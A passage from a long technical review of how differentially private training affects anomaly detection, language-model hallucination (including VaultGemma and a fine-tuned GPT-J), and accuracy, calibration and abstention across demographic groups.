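But the new letters were not really unfamiliar, because they came from the same collection as the 6,000 letters the ordinary model had trained on. Privacy helped by stopping the model from learning to reconstruct letters. When the training data contained only 60 letters, the ordinary model hadn't learned to reconstruct them and could already detect new ones almost perfectly. In that case, the noise added for privacy made detection worse.

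A second experiment is harder to explain this way, because its training data contained no known anomalies. DeepLog, a neural network that monitors computer logs, predicts the next entry and raises an alarm when the actual entry isn't among its top predictions. Du and colleagues trained it on 4,855 normal sessions. Adding DP raised its best F-measure, which penalises both missed anomalies and false alarms, from 93.8% to 96.3%.

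The improvement is smaller against DeepLog's own published result, which had 619 missed anomalies and 833 false alarms, compared with 383 and 762 for one private version. Du and colleagues tried many combinations of noise and alarm threshold for the private version and reported the best, which favours it somewhat. Still, private training on clean data seems to have helped with new anomalies in this case.

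Other work supports the idea behind the digit experiment, though it does not show that DP itself helps. Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2023) found in *ODIM* that generative models fit normal records first and outliers later. The loss separates the two groups well early in training, but their losses overlap after long training. Their method therefore stops training after a few updates, often before the model has gone through the data once. Clipping and noise may have a similar effect by keeping the model from fitting the outliers.

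However, DP didn't improve a later method based on the same observation. In *ALTBI* (2024), training with ε up to 10 lowered the average AUROC from 0.759 to 0.750. Without the method's special techniques, DP lowered it from 0.729 to 0.651. The task was to find outliers inside the training data, where the argument for DP should be strongest.

### The heartbeat study

The clearest evidence of harm comes from Akyol, Szeląg and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Autoencoder for ECG Anomaly Detection on Edge Devices*. They trained autoencoders on 6,294 normal heart recordings, divided among ten simulated hospitals, and used the reconstruction error to detect abnormal recordings. The AUROCs for two types of autoencoder were:

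| Privacy | Variational | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.741 | 0.731 |
| ε = 24 | 0.640 | 0.629 |
| ε = 8 | 0.633 | 0.616 |
| ε = 4 | 0.610 | 0.610 |
| ε = 1 | 0.610 | 0.610 |

Even a very loose privacy budget of ε = 24 removed more than 40% of each model's advantage over chance (an AUROC of 0.5). Federated learning can't explain the drop, because the models without DP were federated too.

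Akyol and colleagues think the noise overwhelmed what the model could learn, so the model reconstructed every recording as roughly the average one. This would explain why two different networks got the same AUROC at two different privacy budgets. If the reconstruction is always the average, the score only measures how far a recording is from the average, whichever network is used. Abnormal recordings are probably a little further away, which would account for the AUROC of 0.610.

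The study's AUROC figures are inconsistent, so the exact numbers need some caution. The overall AUROC is given as 0.74, but those for each type of heart problem are all between 0.44 and 0.50. The overall AUROC compares the same normal recordings with all the abnormal ones together, so it should be close to an average of the individual figures. One of the two sets of results must be wrong. The detectors were also sensitive to choices unrelated to privacy. For example, scaling the recordings differently raised one ordinary model's AUROC from about 0.55 to 0.795.

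### How both results can hold

A detector needs a gap between its scores for normal and abnormal inputs. Suppose an ordinary autoencoder trains on digits mixed with many letters and learns to reconstruct both, with an average error of 1 on digits and 1.5 on letters. Moderate noise might stop it from learning the letters and raise the errors to 2 and 5. It is now worse at reconstructing both but much better at telling letters from digits. With heavy noise it can't reconstruct digits either, so both errors might be 6, leaving no gap.

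If the training data contains only digits, a model trained without privacy might already have a reconstruction error of 1 on digits and 5 on unfamiliar images. Private training then has little to improve, and its noise can still destroy the features that make digits easy to reconstruct. The heart-recording models were in a similar position because they trained only on normal recordings. They also had much less data than the digit models. Each hospital had to add its own noise, and the smallest had just 27 recordings.

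So DP is most likely to help when the training data is contaminated, the anomalies are rare enough for clipping and noise to suppress their influence, and the dataset is large enough for the model to learn the normal pattern anyway. The log experiment suggests contamination isn't always necessary.

### Classifiers

None of this directly answers the question for classifiers, which usually have no reconstruction error to use. Standard detectors instead use the classifier's confidence, logits or internal features. Direct tests of these detectors on classifiers trained with DP-SGD are hard to find, so there is little evidence that private training generally harms OOD detection.

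Du and colleagues did test a digit classifier, but on detecting altered training images rather than unfamiliar inputs. They changed four pixels in 1% of the training images and mislabelled them, as an attacker might. The classifier's loss on these labels identified the altered images with an AUROC of 0.952 after ordinary training and 0.999 after training with clipping alone. But this loss can't be computed for a new input, because it has no label.

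Zhang and colleagues' transfer results allow a rough estimate of each model's average confidence, which equals its accuracy plus its ECE if the model is overconfident at every level. By this estimate, the average confidence of the ordinary model trained on QNLI fell from about 0.94 on familiar data to 0.81 on Scitail and 0.73 on HANS. The private model's average was above 0.99 on all three. Among the models trained on MNLI, the ordinary one's confidence didn't fall much on unfamiliar text either, so privacy could do less damage.

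The private model could still detect unfamiliar inputs well despite these averages, because detection depends only on the order of the scores. Measuring the AUROC for separating familiar from unfamiliar inputs, for the same classifier with and without DP, would show whether it does.

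## Do private language models make up more facts?

A larger share of what private language models write is false. Most of the evidence on these false statements, usually called hallucinations, comes from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, a 2026 study by Krithika Ramesh and three colleagues. In its main fine-tuning experiment, the share rises because private models write fewer true statements, while the number of false ones barely changes. The study's models are small by current standards.

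### Fine-tuning on new articles

To see what a private model learns, the researchers needed facts that could not have been in its earlier training data. They chose GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model whose public training data ends in 2020, and collected Wikipedia articles created later, 124 on AI and 231 on science. They mixed these with 20,000 other articles because private training needs a lot of data. They then fine-tuned the model to write an article when given its title.

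A second language model then split each generated article into short claims and checked them against the real one. The factual score is the percentage of claims that pass:

| Model | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned on other Wikipedia articles only | 30.3 | 52.6 |
| Fine-tuned on the new articles, no privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| The same, ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
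| The same, ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

On AI topics, ordinary fine-tuning raised the score by 4.8 points. Private fine-tuning raised it by 0.9 points at ε = 16 and lowered it by 1.3 at ε = 8. Both private models still scored higher than the model in the second row, which was trained to write Wikipedia articles but wasn't trained on the new ones. So private fine-tuning seems to have blocked most of the new learning without making the model much worse.

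Ramesh and colleagues conclude that private models write false content in place of the facts they failed to learn, but their counts fit better with the models leaving those facts out. On AI topics, the ordinary model made 11.1 claims per article, and the private ones made 10.6 (ε = 16) and 10.2 (ε = 8). Multiplying these counts by the scores gives roughly 4.2, 3.6 and 3.2 supported claims per article, and 6.9, 7.0 and 7.0 unsupported ones. On science topics, the number of unsupported claims fell slightly.

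The false claims can still be wildly wrong. The ordinary model repeatedly wrote that AlphaEvolve, an AI system for designing algorithms, generates molecular structures, while both private models repeatedly described it as a shooter video game. A common way to catch made-up facts is to ask several times and see whether the answer changes, which can miss errors that a model repeats.

The differences in score are small, and their statistical significance depends on the test. All four gaps between private and ordinary fine-tuning are significant if every generated article counts as a separate observation, but this overstates the evidence because several articles share each topic. When the researchers compared the models topic by topic, using each model's worst article, the gap for AI topics at ε = 16 was no longer significant (p = 0.079). The size of the gap also depends on the checker. With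 a different language model as the checker, the gap on science topics at ε = 8 was only 1.7 points, and it disappeared with more random word sampling.

Human raters found a larger effect. Five computer science students judged claims about 30 AI topics, half of them topics on which both models had scored well and half on which both had scored badly. They compared the ordinary model with the one at ε = 16:

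| Topics | Claims true, ordinary | Claims true, private | Supported by the article, ordinary | Supported by the article, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models scored well | 51% | 43% | 54% | 32% |
| Both models scored badly | 18% | 17% | 19% | 9% |

The raters agreed with the automatic checker less often on the private model's text than on the ordinary model's. The checker may therefore be missing some of the harm, although 30 topics are too few to estimate how much.

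The training runs differed in batch size and number of epochs as well as privacy. The ordinary model trained for 15 epochs in batches of 8, and the private ones for 20 epochs in batches of 4,096, so the ordinary model took about 380 times as many steps. Large batches are a normal part of private training, so the comparison is fair for a developer choosing between the two methods. But the study has no non-private model trained with the larger batches, so it can't show how much of the loss comes from clipping and noise.

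GPT-J retained older knowledge about as well after private fine-tuning as after ordinary fine-tuning. On 250 Wikipedia articles it had seen in its original training, it scored 30.4 after ordinary fine-tuning, 29.5 after private fine-tuning at ε = 16, and 30.6 at ε = 8.

### Private from the start

Private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) trained a language model from scratch with DP. The model has one billion parameters and was the largest privately trained model with openly available weights when it was released. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). The team prompted it with the beginnings of about a million training passages and found no case where it continued one from memory. Every earlier model in Google's open Gemma family had continued some passages from memory.

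The design relied on scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, data and training computation. McKenna, Huang and colleagues derived scaling laws for private training in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) by training models of 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 levels of noise. They found that the best private model for a given amount of computation is far smaller than the best ordinary one. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best size is about 100 million parameters under DP and 10 billion without it.

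The noise explains much of this. DP-SGD adds it to every parameter's gradient, so its total length grows with the square root of the number of parameters, while clipping holds the average gradient to length C or less. VaultGemma's noise had a standard deviation of 0.614C and its batches held about 518,000 sequences. After division by the batch size, the noise on each parameter is about 0.0000012C. Over a billion parameters, that comes to a total length of

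0.0000012C × √1,000,000,000 ≈ 0.04C.

With batches of 1,000 sequences, the total would be about 19C, and the noise would drown the gradient.

Large batches use computation that could otherwise go toward training a larger model. VaultGemma processed about 53,000 tokens per parameter, whereas the usual recommendation for non-private training is about 20. McKenna and colleagues also found that, with 100 million records and ε = 1, computation beyond about 10²⁰ operations brought little benefit unless the data or the privacy budget also grew.

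Ramesh and colleagues gave VaultGemma the same writing task as GPT-J, along with three ordinary Gemma models and GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019:

| Model | Parameters | AI topics | Science topics | Older Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 51.9 | 50.4 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 49.4 | 50.3 | 28.7 |
| Gemma | 2 billion | 49.6 | 51.4 | 29.3 |
| VaultGemma | 1 billion | 43.2 | 39.5 | 22.0 |
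| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 27.7 | 39.1 | 17.6 |

VaultGemma scored significantly below all three ordinary Gemma models on the AI and science topics. On science, it did no better than GPT-2 XL, which came out in 2019, before the articles existed, and whose training data excluded Wikipedia. VaultGemma did much better than GPT-2 XL on AI topics, but many of those, such as ChatGPT, did not exist in 2019.

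None of these models is a proper control. Gemma 3 is the same size as VaultGemma but was trained on a different data mixture and with a newer recipe than the Gemma 2 recipe VaultGemma uses. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 shares VaultGemma's data mixture but has twice as many parameters. VaultGemma was also trained on shorter sequences to make room for its very large batches. A clean test would repeat VaultGemma's training without clipping and noise.

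Even so, these differences probably don't explain the whole gap. The ordinary Gemma models also differ from one another in size and data, yet their scores are within 2.5 points of each other on AI topics and 1.1 points on science. VaultGemma scores below the worst of them by 6.2 points on AI topics and 10.8 on science.

Ordinary benchmarks also suggest that private models are much worse at recalling facts. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, Sinha and colleagues report 11.2% for VaultGemma and 39.8% for Gemma 3. The gap is smaller on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science, where VaultGemma scores 51.8% and Gemma 3 scores 71.3%.

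### Facts seen once

Language models have a statistical reason to make things up even without DP. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove that, with high probability,

share of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small terms.

The "share of facts seen once" is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training documents. The small terms shrink as the data grows and as possible falsehoods increasingly outnumber truths.

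Suppose a model trains on 1,000 documents that each mention what somebody had for lunch, and 200 of these lunches appear only once. By the Good-Turing estimate, the next document has about a 20% chance of mentioning a lunch that is not among the thousand. A calibrated model should therefore give about 20% of its probability to lunches that are not in its training data. The data don't show which of these lunches really happened, and almost all conceivable claims about lunch are false, so about 20% of the model's statements will be false.

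The proof assumes that the training data contains no errors and that the facts are arbitrary, with no pattern that reveals an unseen one. It gives no reason to expect a model to get arithmetic wrong. It also uses an unusual definition of calibration. A model is calibrated if, for every probability z, the statements it would produce with probability z have an average probability of z in real text. ECE instead compares confidence with accuracy.

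A badly calibrated private model does not necessarily make up fewer facts, even though the bound subtracts miscalibration, because the bound is only a minimum on false statements. A miscalibrated model may never be wrong, if it only repeats its training documents, or nearly always wrong, if it writes random sentences about lunch. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that, in the same framework, a model that gives any probability to statements outside its training data will very probably produce false ones, whether or not it is calibrated.

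Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, deliberately moved probability towards the training data. They fine-tuned small language models on invented biographies and repeated a random 5% of the examples ten times. In one model, repeating them late in training made the model overconfident about those examples and cut its false statements by about 40%. In two GPT-2 models, false statements fell by 8–10%, and only when the repetition came early.

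Ramesh and colleagues built a simple language model that produced more false sentences as they added more privacy noise. The model counts which word follows which in sentences of the form "person, food, place". They added random noise to every count, including the zeros for word pairs that never occurred, and replaced any negative result with zero.

Adding noise to a model's counts can make it produce falsehoods. Suppose one person appears three times in the data, always with pizza, and there are 24 other foods. Without noise, the model always follows this person's name with pizza. Adding Laplace noise of scale 1 and setting negative counts to zero raises each of the 24 zeros by 0.5 on average. The other foods then have a total count of about 12 against pizza's 3, so pizza's probability falls to roughly 20%. DP-SGD adds noise to gradients, not counts, so this example doesn't prove that noise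 creates falsehoods in a large model.

### More candidate words

In the fine-tuned GPT-J, Ramesh and colleagues found a similar spreading of probability. They measured it in two ways at each position in the text. The nucleus size is the smallest number of words that together hold 90% of the probability. The effective vocabulary is

exp(−Σ p ln p),

where the sum runs over the probabilities p of all possible next words. If k words are equally likely and the rest impossible, it equals k.

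For example, a model might have to complete "The company was founded in" with one of four years, of which 1994 is right:

| Distribution | 1994 | 1995 | 1993 | 1996 | Nucleus size | Effective vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Flat | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 3 | 3.0 |

If the model picks words according to these probabilities, it names a wrong year 8% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second. Both measures were higher for the private models than for the ordinary one, and higher at ε = 8 than at ε = 16.

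But flattening alone is a weak explanation for the false claims. The main scores come from text generated at a temperature of 0.3, which means raising each probability to the power 1/0.3 and rescaling. This favours the most probable word so strongly that the flat distribution above would give a wrong year only about 3% of the time. Private training has to make a wrong word the most probable one to cause many errors at this setting.

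The study found some evidence of such reordering. The researchers measured the overlap between each private model's nucleus and the ordinary model's by dividing the number of words in both by the number in either. The overlap averaged about 0.71 on articles from GPT-J's original training and 0.62 on the new ones. The private models' probabilities were flatter on the old articles too, yet their factual scores there hardly changed. Perhaps the distributions on new topics are flat mostly because the models have not learned the facts. A model that has not learned a date, for example, would spread its probability over many years.

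### How often a fact must recur

In a separate experiment, Ramesh and colleagues invented 30 facts, such as "the capital of zephyria is mordath", and trained GPT-2 on them for 15 epochs. Each fact appeared 1, 3, 7, 15, 30 or 60 times per epoch, with five facts at each frequency. They counted a frequency as sufficient if the model gave the right answers an average probability of at least 0.5.

| Noise (σ) | ε | Repetitions per epoch needed |
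|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1,311 | 7 or 30 (the paper gives both) |
| 0.5 | 30 | 60 |
| 0.7 | 13 | More than 60 |
| 1.0 | 6 | More than 60 |

A model trained from random weights rather than pre-trained ones needed 30 repetitions to learn a fact, even at ε = 1,311, and learned no facts at stricter privacy budgets.

The run with σ = 0 still clipped the gradients, and it learned facts that appeared once per epoch, so the noise prevented learning in this experiment. The privacy guarantee itself would allow a model to learn a fact with 60 copies, because ε = 13 for one example becomes about 800 for a group of 60, which rules out almost nothing.

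The thresholds probably don't carry over to larger training runs. The whole dataset had 580 examples per epoch and the batches held only 64, so at σ = 0.7 the noise on each parameter was about 9,000 times larger, relative to C, than VaultGemma's. A fact that appears 60 times in a large corpus might do better or worse. It would face much less noise, but it would also make up a far smaller share of each batch. (Here it was a tenth of the data.)

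If private models do need many repetitions to learn a fact, the Kalai–Vempala bound will underestimate how often they make up facts. The bound is based on facts seen once in training, but a private model may also fail on facts seen five or ten times.

### Flat probabilities and overconfident classifiers

Privately trained classifiers are often overconfident, mainly because of clipping, whereas these language models spread their probability more widely. The two findings are compatible, partly because overconfidence depends on how probabilities compare with accuracy, which effective vocabulary does not take into account. Suppose an ordinary model gives its top word a probability of 0.90 on average and is right 88% of the time, while a private model gives 0.60 and is right 40% of the time. The private model's probabilities are flatter, but its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 20 percentage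 points, compared with 2 for the ordinary model. The hallucination study does not report how often the top word was right at each level of confidence, so the private GPT-J could be overconfident, underconfident or neither.

The tasks also differ. The text classifiers that Zhang and colleagues tested choose between two or three labels, each with thousands of training examples, so their clipped gradients can still add up to a strong signal for one label. A language model has to pick a date or a name from a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, often using a fact learned from a single document. The signal for the right word is therefore small, and the noise can easily hide it.

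Clipping may still contribute to the false statements, since surprising facts tend to produce long gradients. Ramesh and colleagues compared the strength of the gradients and the noise during fine-tuning and concluded that the damage came from clipping early on and from noise later.

### Models that can decline

All of these experiments used models that had learned to continue text, and none of them was trained to refuse or express doubt. GPT-J had learned from thousands of finished articles that an article follows a title, so it wrote one whether or not it had learned the facts.

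Refusal could change the results considerably. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extend the earlier bound to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". A model that always says this makes no errors. They blame the persistence of false answers largely on grading. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while declining earns nothing. If a wrong answer instead loses one point, the same guess earns 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points on average, so the model does better to decline.

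A private model's flatter probabilities might even help it decline to answer, provided that they are flatter just before false statements than just before true ones. The study reports averages over all positions in a text, which cannot show this. Refusal training would also have to stay within the privacy budget. Training on public examples uses none of that budget, but teaching a model which private facts it failed to learn means using the private records again, which uses more of it.

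## Which groups lose most?

Private training usually reduces accuracy most for groups whose records are few and hard to fit. Several studies have measured this, although the results in medicine are mixed. The same groups plausibly also get the least reliable confidence scores, but that is mostly an inference from the accuracy results.

### How clipping and noise treat a small group

Suppose a batch has 95 examples from a majority group and 5 from a minority. The model fits the majority fairly well, so each majority gradient has length 1. It fits the minority badly, so each minority gradient has length 10. Within each group, all the gradients point the same way. Without clipping, the majority contributes 95 to the sum and the minority contributes 50, which is 34% of the total. Clipping at C = 1 reduces the minority's contribution to 5, or 5% of the total. This removes most of the correction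 that the long gradients would have made to the poor fit.

Clipping also changes the direction of the model's update. If the two groups' gradients are at right angles, the unclipped sum points 28 degrees away from the majority's gradient, and the clipped sum only 3 degrees away. *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (Esipova et al., 2022) attributes the unequal losses to such changes of direction.

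Clipping can increase a small group's influence when the group is easy to fit and the majority is hard to fit. For example, if gradient lengths were 0.5 for the minority and 10 for the majority, clipping at 1 would raise the minority's share from 0.3% to 2.6%.

Noise hurts small groups whether they are easy or hard to learn, because its size doesn't depend on how many records a group has. With σ = 5 and C = 1, the noise along any one direction has a standard deviation of 5. That is small compared with the majority's clipped contribution of 95, but as large as the minority's contribution of 5. In about 16% of steps, the noise would reverse the minority's contribution and move the model in the opposite direction. Over many steps the signal adds up faster than the noise, but every step uses some of the privacy budget.

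Under a strict enough privacy budget, no algorithm can learn much from a very small group. If a group has five records, a guarantee of ε for one record becomes 5ε for the group. At ε = 0.1, deleting the whole group can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 1.65 (ignoring δ), so the model must behave almost as it would without the group. The same limit applies to a single record, such as the lone outlier that private logistic regressions misclassified. At ε = 8, the factor for the five-record group is e⁴⁰, which is too loose to matter, so any loss comes from the training method.

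### Measured losses of accuracy

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) made the problem widely known with *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*. They trained image and text classifiers with DP-SGD and found that accuracy fell much more for under-represented classes and groups. For example, a gender classifier was less accurate on Black faces than on white ones, and the gap was wider with DP than without it. They attribute this to both clipping and noise, and add that the groups that lose accuracy are often more complex as well as smaller.

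An accuracy gap between groups may exist before DP is applied, so researchers need a measure that isolates DP's effect. *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024) uses a measure from Esipova and colleagues, which subtracts the private model's average accuracy from the ordinary model's accuracy for each group, then compares the results across groups. If DP lowers one group's accuracy from 95% to 92% and another's from 85% to 70%, the losses are 3 and 15 points, so DP has added 12 points to an existing 10-point gap.

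*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues, 2026) tested private neural networks and random forests on variants of six common datasets. Some subgroups kept acceptable accuracy, while others, often under-represented ones, fell to nearly random accuracy. However, the subgroups combine a sensitive attribute with the true outcome, such as women with a favourable outcome. A model that predicts the common outcome too often does badly on everyone with the rare one, so some of the accuracy loss may reflect rare outcomes rather than demographic groups.

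### Whose records shape the predictions

In their 2020 study of intensive care, Suriyakumar and colleagues expected DP to widen the gaps between white and Black patients. They compared the two groups on AUROC, the rate of positive predictions, and the shares of positive and negative cases the model classified correctly. On average, DP barely changed any of these gaps, probably because many of the private models had become so poor. A model that performs close to chance has little room to be more accurate for one group than the other.

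They therefore also examined whose training records the predictions depended on. An influence function estimates how the loss on one test patient would change if certain training records were missing. A positive value means that the records helped, and a negative one that they did harm. The method requires a smooth, convex loss, so they applied it only to the logistic regression that predicted deaths. For Black test patients, the results were (mean ± standard deviation):

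| Privacy | Influence of white patients' records | Influence of Black patients' records | Group named as most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 ± 1.39 | 0.44 ± 2.19 | Black |
| ε = 3.5 | −0.40 ± 4.10 | 0.12 ± 1.45 | White |

Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that DP gives majority groups unfair influence. Similarly, they report that with DP the most helpful records came from survivors, who were much more numerous, instead of from patients who died.

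The averages don't support the word "helpful", though. Under DP, Black patients' records still helped predictions for Black test patients on average, while white patients' records harmed them. The average influence was slightly positive for patients who died (0.04) and negative for survivors (−0.14). The "most helpful" labels may reflect the largest individual values, which are more likely to come from the group whose influence varies more. It is safer to conclude that white patients' records came to have the most influence on predictions for Black patients, sometimes helping and sometimes harming them.

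### Age and sex in the X-ray study

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues compared men with women, and compared patients across three age bands (under 40, 40 to 69, and 70 or over). They define the age gap as the AUROC of the best age band minus that of the worst. The table shows averages across the five datasets, and the private models have ε ≤ 1. The "worst subgroup" is the sex or age band with the lowest AUROC. The last two columns show how much AUROC fell with DP.

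| Starting point | Age gap, ordinary | Age gap, private | AUROC of worst subgroup, private | Loss, worst subgroup | Loss, all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.048 | 0.036 | 0.498 | 0.114 | 0.118 |
| Labelled photographs | 0.066 | 0.062 | 0.613 | 0.177 | 0.178 |
| Unlabelled web images | 0.050 | 0.062 | 0.663 | 0.156 | 0.125 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.039 | 0.044 | 0.782 | 0.059 | 0.051 |
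| Chest X-rays, with DP | 0.061 | 0.072 | 0.697 | 0.093 | 0.073 |

The age gap grew for three starting points and shrank for the other two. Where it grew, the worst subgroup also lost more than patients overall. The gap between men and women was smaller than the age gap, at 0.005 to 0.019 for the private models.

A model can have a narrow gap between groups because it fails for all of them. The private network that started from random weights had the narrowest age gap, but its AUROC was between 0.464 and 0.541 in every subgroup of every dataset. The private network pretrained on chest X-rays had a similar gap and an AUROC of 0.782 in its worst subgroup. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the worst subgroup's score alongside the gap.

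They suggest that clipping and noise weaken the signal most for small groups in which some findings are unusually common or rare. Size alone doesn't explain their results. The oldest patients were the worst subgroup in 20 of the 25 private comparisons, but they were the smallest age band in only two of the five test sets. They were also the sickest. In the CheXpert dataset, 6% of X-rays from patients aged 70 or over showed no finding, compared with 23% from patients under 40. One disease may be harder to pick out when several are present, which would make these X-rays hard for a model to fit. That would also explain why the age gap exists even without DP.

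The changes in the gap are small, between 0.004 and 0.012, and each comes from one training run per dataset and setting. The VinDr-CXR dataset has only 69 test X-rays from patients known to be 70 or over, and about three of them show a partly collapsed lung. It still counts for a fifth of the average. A repeat of the study could easily find the gap growing for two or four starting points instead.

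Other medical results are also mixed. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues report that private training on an earlier large collection of chest X-rays mostly did not increase disparities by age or sex. Mohammadi and colleagues report that DP affected age groups unequally in the detection of neurological disorders from speech.

### Calibration within groups

A model can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated for every group. Suppose it makes one prediction for each of 100 patients, all with 80% confidence, and 80 of the predictions are right. Group A has 80 of the patients, and the model is right about 72 of them, or 90%. Group B has the other 20, and the model is right about only 8, or 40%. The overall expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but the model is underconfident by 10 percentage points for group A and overconfident by 40 for group B. Researchers have to compute the ECE separately for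 each group to detect this.

There are two reasons to expect DP to cause such errors. The first applies to models that are nearly certain of every prediction. In the private text models that Zhang and colleagues tested, the ECE was almost equal to the error rate. If that also holds within each group, a group with a 5% error rate has an ECE of about 0.05, and one with a 25% error rate has an ECE of about 0.25. DP would then raise a group's ECE by about as much as it raises the group's error rate. This argument fails if the private model is less confident on the groups where it is less accurate, as a well-calibrated model would be.

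The other reason applies to models that have learned very little and predict roughly the base rate for everybody. In the test set of PadChest, another of the X-ray datasets, about 9% of images show an enlarged heart, but the figure varies greatly with age. A model that gave every image a probability of 9% would have an overall ECE of about zero and these errors within age bands:

| Age | X-rays with an enlarged heart | Predicted | Error |
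|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 1% | 9% | 8 points too high |
| 40 to 69 | 5% | 9% | 4 points too high |
| 70 or over | 18% | 9% | 9 points too low |

The private network that started from random weights may have been close to this, so it might have greatly underestimated older patients' risk despite its low ECE. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues computed the ECE for each subgroup, but the only subgroup results they published are AUROCs, which can't reveal such errors.

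Of the 74 medical studies that Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed, published up to March 2025, only five examined fairness under DP. These five cover chest X-rays, CT scans, speech and artificial health records. All of them consider age and sex, and one also considers race. The review lists group-wise calibration as a measure of fairness but doesn't link it to any of the five.

The paper also warns that DP may distort probabilities and so make other fairness measures less reliable. For example, if a hospital followed up every patient with a predicted risk above 10%, the base-rate model in the PadChest example would flag nobody in any age band. The rate of positive predictions and the share of sick patients flagged would both be zero in every band, so neither measure would show a disparity.

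### Abstention within groups

Abstention can make group differences worse even without DP. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) that declining to answer when confidence is low can widen the accuracy gap between groups while raising accuracy overall. Here is an invented example with 100 patients in each group:

| | Accuracy on all patients | Patients above the confidence threshold | Of these, right | Accuracy after abstention |
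|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 75 | 72 | 96% |
| Group B | 60% | 50 | 28 | 56% |
| Both | 75% | 125 | 100 | 80% |

Abstention raises overall accuracy from 75% to 80% but widens the accuracy gap between the groups from 30 points to 40. Group B gets fewer answers, and they are less accurate than before, because the model is more often confident when it is wrong about group B than when it is right. A single confidence threshold for everybody therefore removes 32 of group B's 60 right answers but only 18 of its 40 wrong ones. In group A, confidence is a good guide to whether an answer is right, and the same threshold removes 7 of the 10 wrong answers.

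DP could plausibly produce this pattern. When Rabanser and colleagues removed most of one class from the training images, their private models often released wrong answers in that class before right ones, while the ordinary models did not. The experiment concerned classes of images rather than groups of people, so it doesn't show how abstention would affect groups such as older patients. A direct test would compare each group's accuracy and answer rate at the same threshold, with and without DP.

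### Remedies aimed at groups

One possible remedy is to give each group its own clipping threshold. In the first example of this section, raising C from 1 to 10 for the minority would restore its 34% share of the sum. But one minority record could then shift the sum by 10, so the same privacy guarantee would need ten times as much noise:

| Clipping | Majority's contribution | Minority's contribution | Noise at σ = 5 |
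|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1 for everybody | 95 | 5 | 5 |
| C = 10 for the minority | 95 | 50 | 50 |

The minority's signal has grown by the same factor as the noise, so it is no clearer than before, while the majority's signal is ten times weaker relative to the noise. The minority can still benefit, because training no longer fits the model almost exclusively to the majority, but the majority loses accuracy. Shrinking every gradient to a tenth of its length and keeping C = 1 would have the same effect. Anyone using this kind of method, or another designed to close accuracy gaps, such as the one in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), should therefore check every group's accuracy as well as the gap.

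A developer could avoid the extra noise by accepting a weaker guarantee for the minority. Suriyakumar and colleagues reject this for medicine. Patients who already have reason to distrust hospitals would have to choose between a private prediction that leads to worse care and a more accurate one that might reveal, for example, a past abortion.

Group-specific clipping can also help protect every group's privacy equally. An attacker who tries to guess whether a record was in the training data succeeds more often for some groups than for others. In *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the groups that contribute most to the model's updates tend to leak most. Their algorithm estimates each group's contribution at every step and clips the largest contributors more heavily. The estimates use private data, so they need noise and use some of the privacy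 budget. Yang and colleagues keep that amount small by making this noise about ten times stronger than the noise in training.

They measure the attacker's advantage over random guessing and take the difference between the most and least exposed groups. At ε = 10, the results on two image datasets were:

| Training | Digits: accuracy | Digits: difference in risk | Faces: accuracy | Faces: difference in risk |
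|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.9% | 4.9 points | 85.9% | 1.8 points |
| DP-SGD | 94.5% | 3.5 points | 86.8% | 1.2 points |
| DP-SGD with group clipping | 92.6% | 2.9 points | 84.6% | 0.7 points |

Standard DP-SGD made privacy risks more equal between groups, and group clipping reduced the difference further but lowered accuracy by about two points. On two tables of personal records, the loss was under 0.2 points. The method neither worsened nor removed existing differences in outcomes between groups. If a minority leaks more because its gradients are long, clipping them harder makes privacy more equal but accuracy less equal.

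Another approach is worst-group training, which minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss, instead of the average loss over all examples, usually by giving that group's examples more weight. Under DP-SGD, clipping can cancel the weights. A weight of 5 increases a minority gradient's length from 10 to 50, but clipping at C = 1 cuts it to 1 either way. Drawing the minority's records more often avoids this, but DP-SGD's guarantee relies partly on each record having only a small chance of entering any step. Records drawn more often lose more privacy unless the developer adds more noise. Finding the group with the highest loss also uses private data.

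The combination may still be worthwhile. Suleymanov and colleagues cite work by Hansen and colleagues in which DP sometimes reduced disparities between groups when combined with this kind of training. But a lower loss in the worst group doesn't guarantee that the model's confidence matches its accuracy for that group.

These methods also require a group label for each training record. An organisation that has minimized its data may have deleted those labels or never collected them.

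## Does collecting less data have the same effect?
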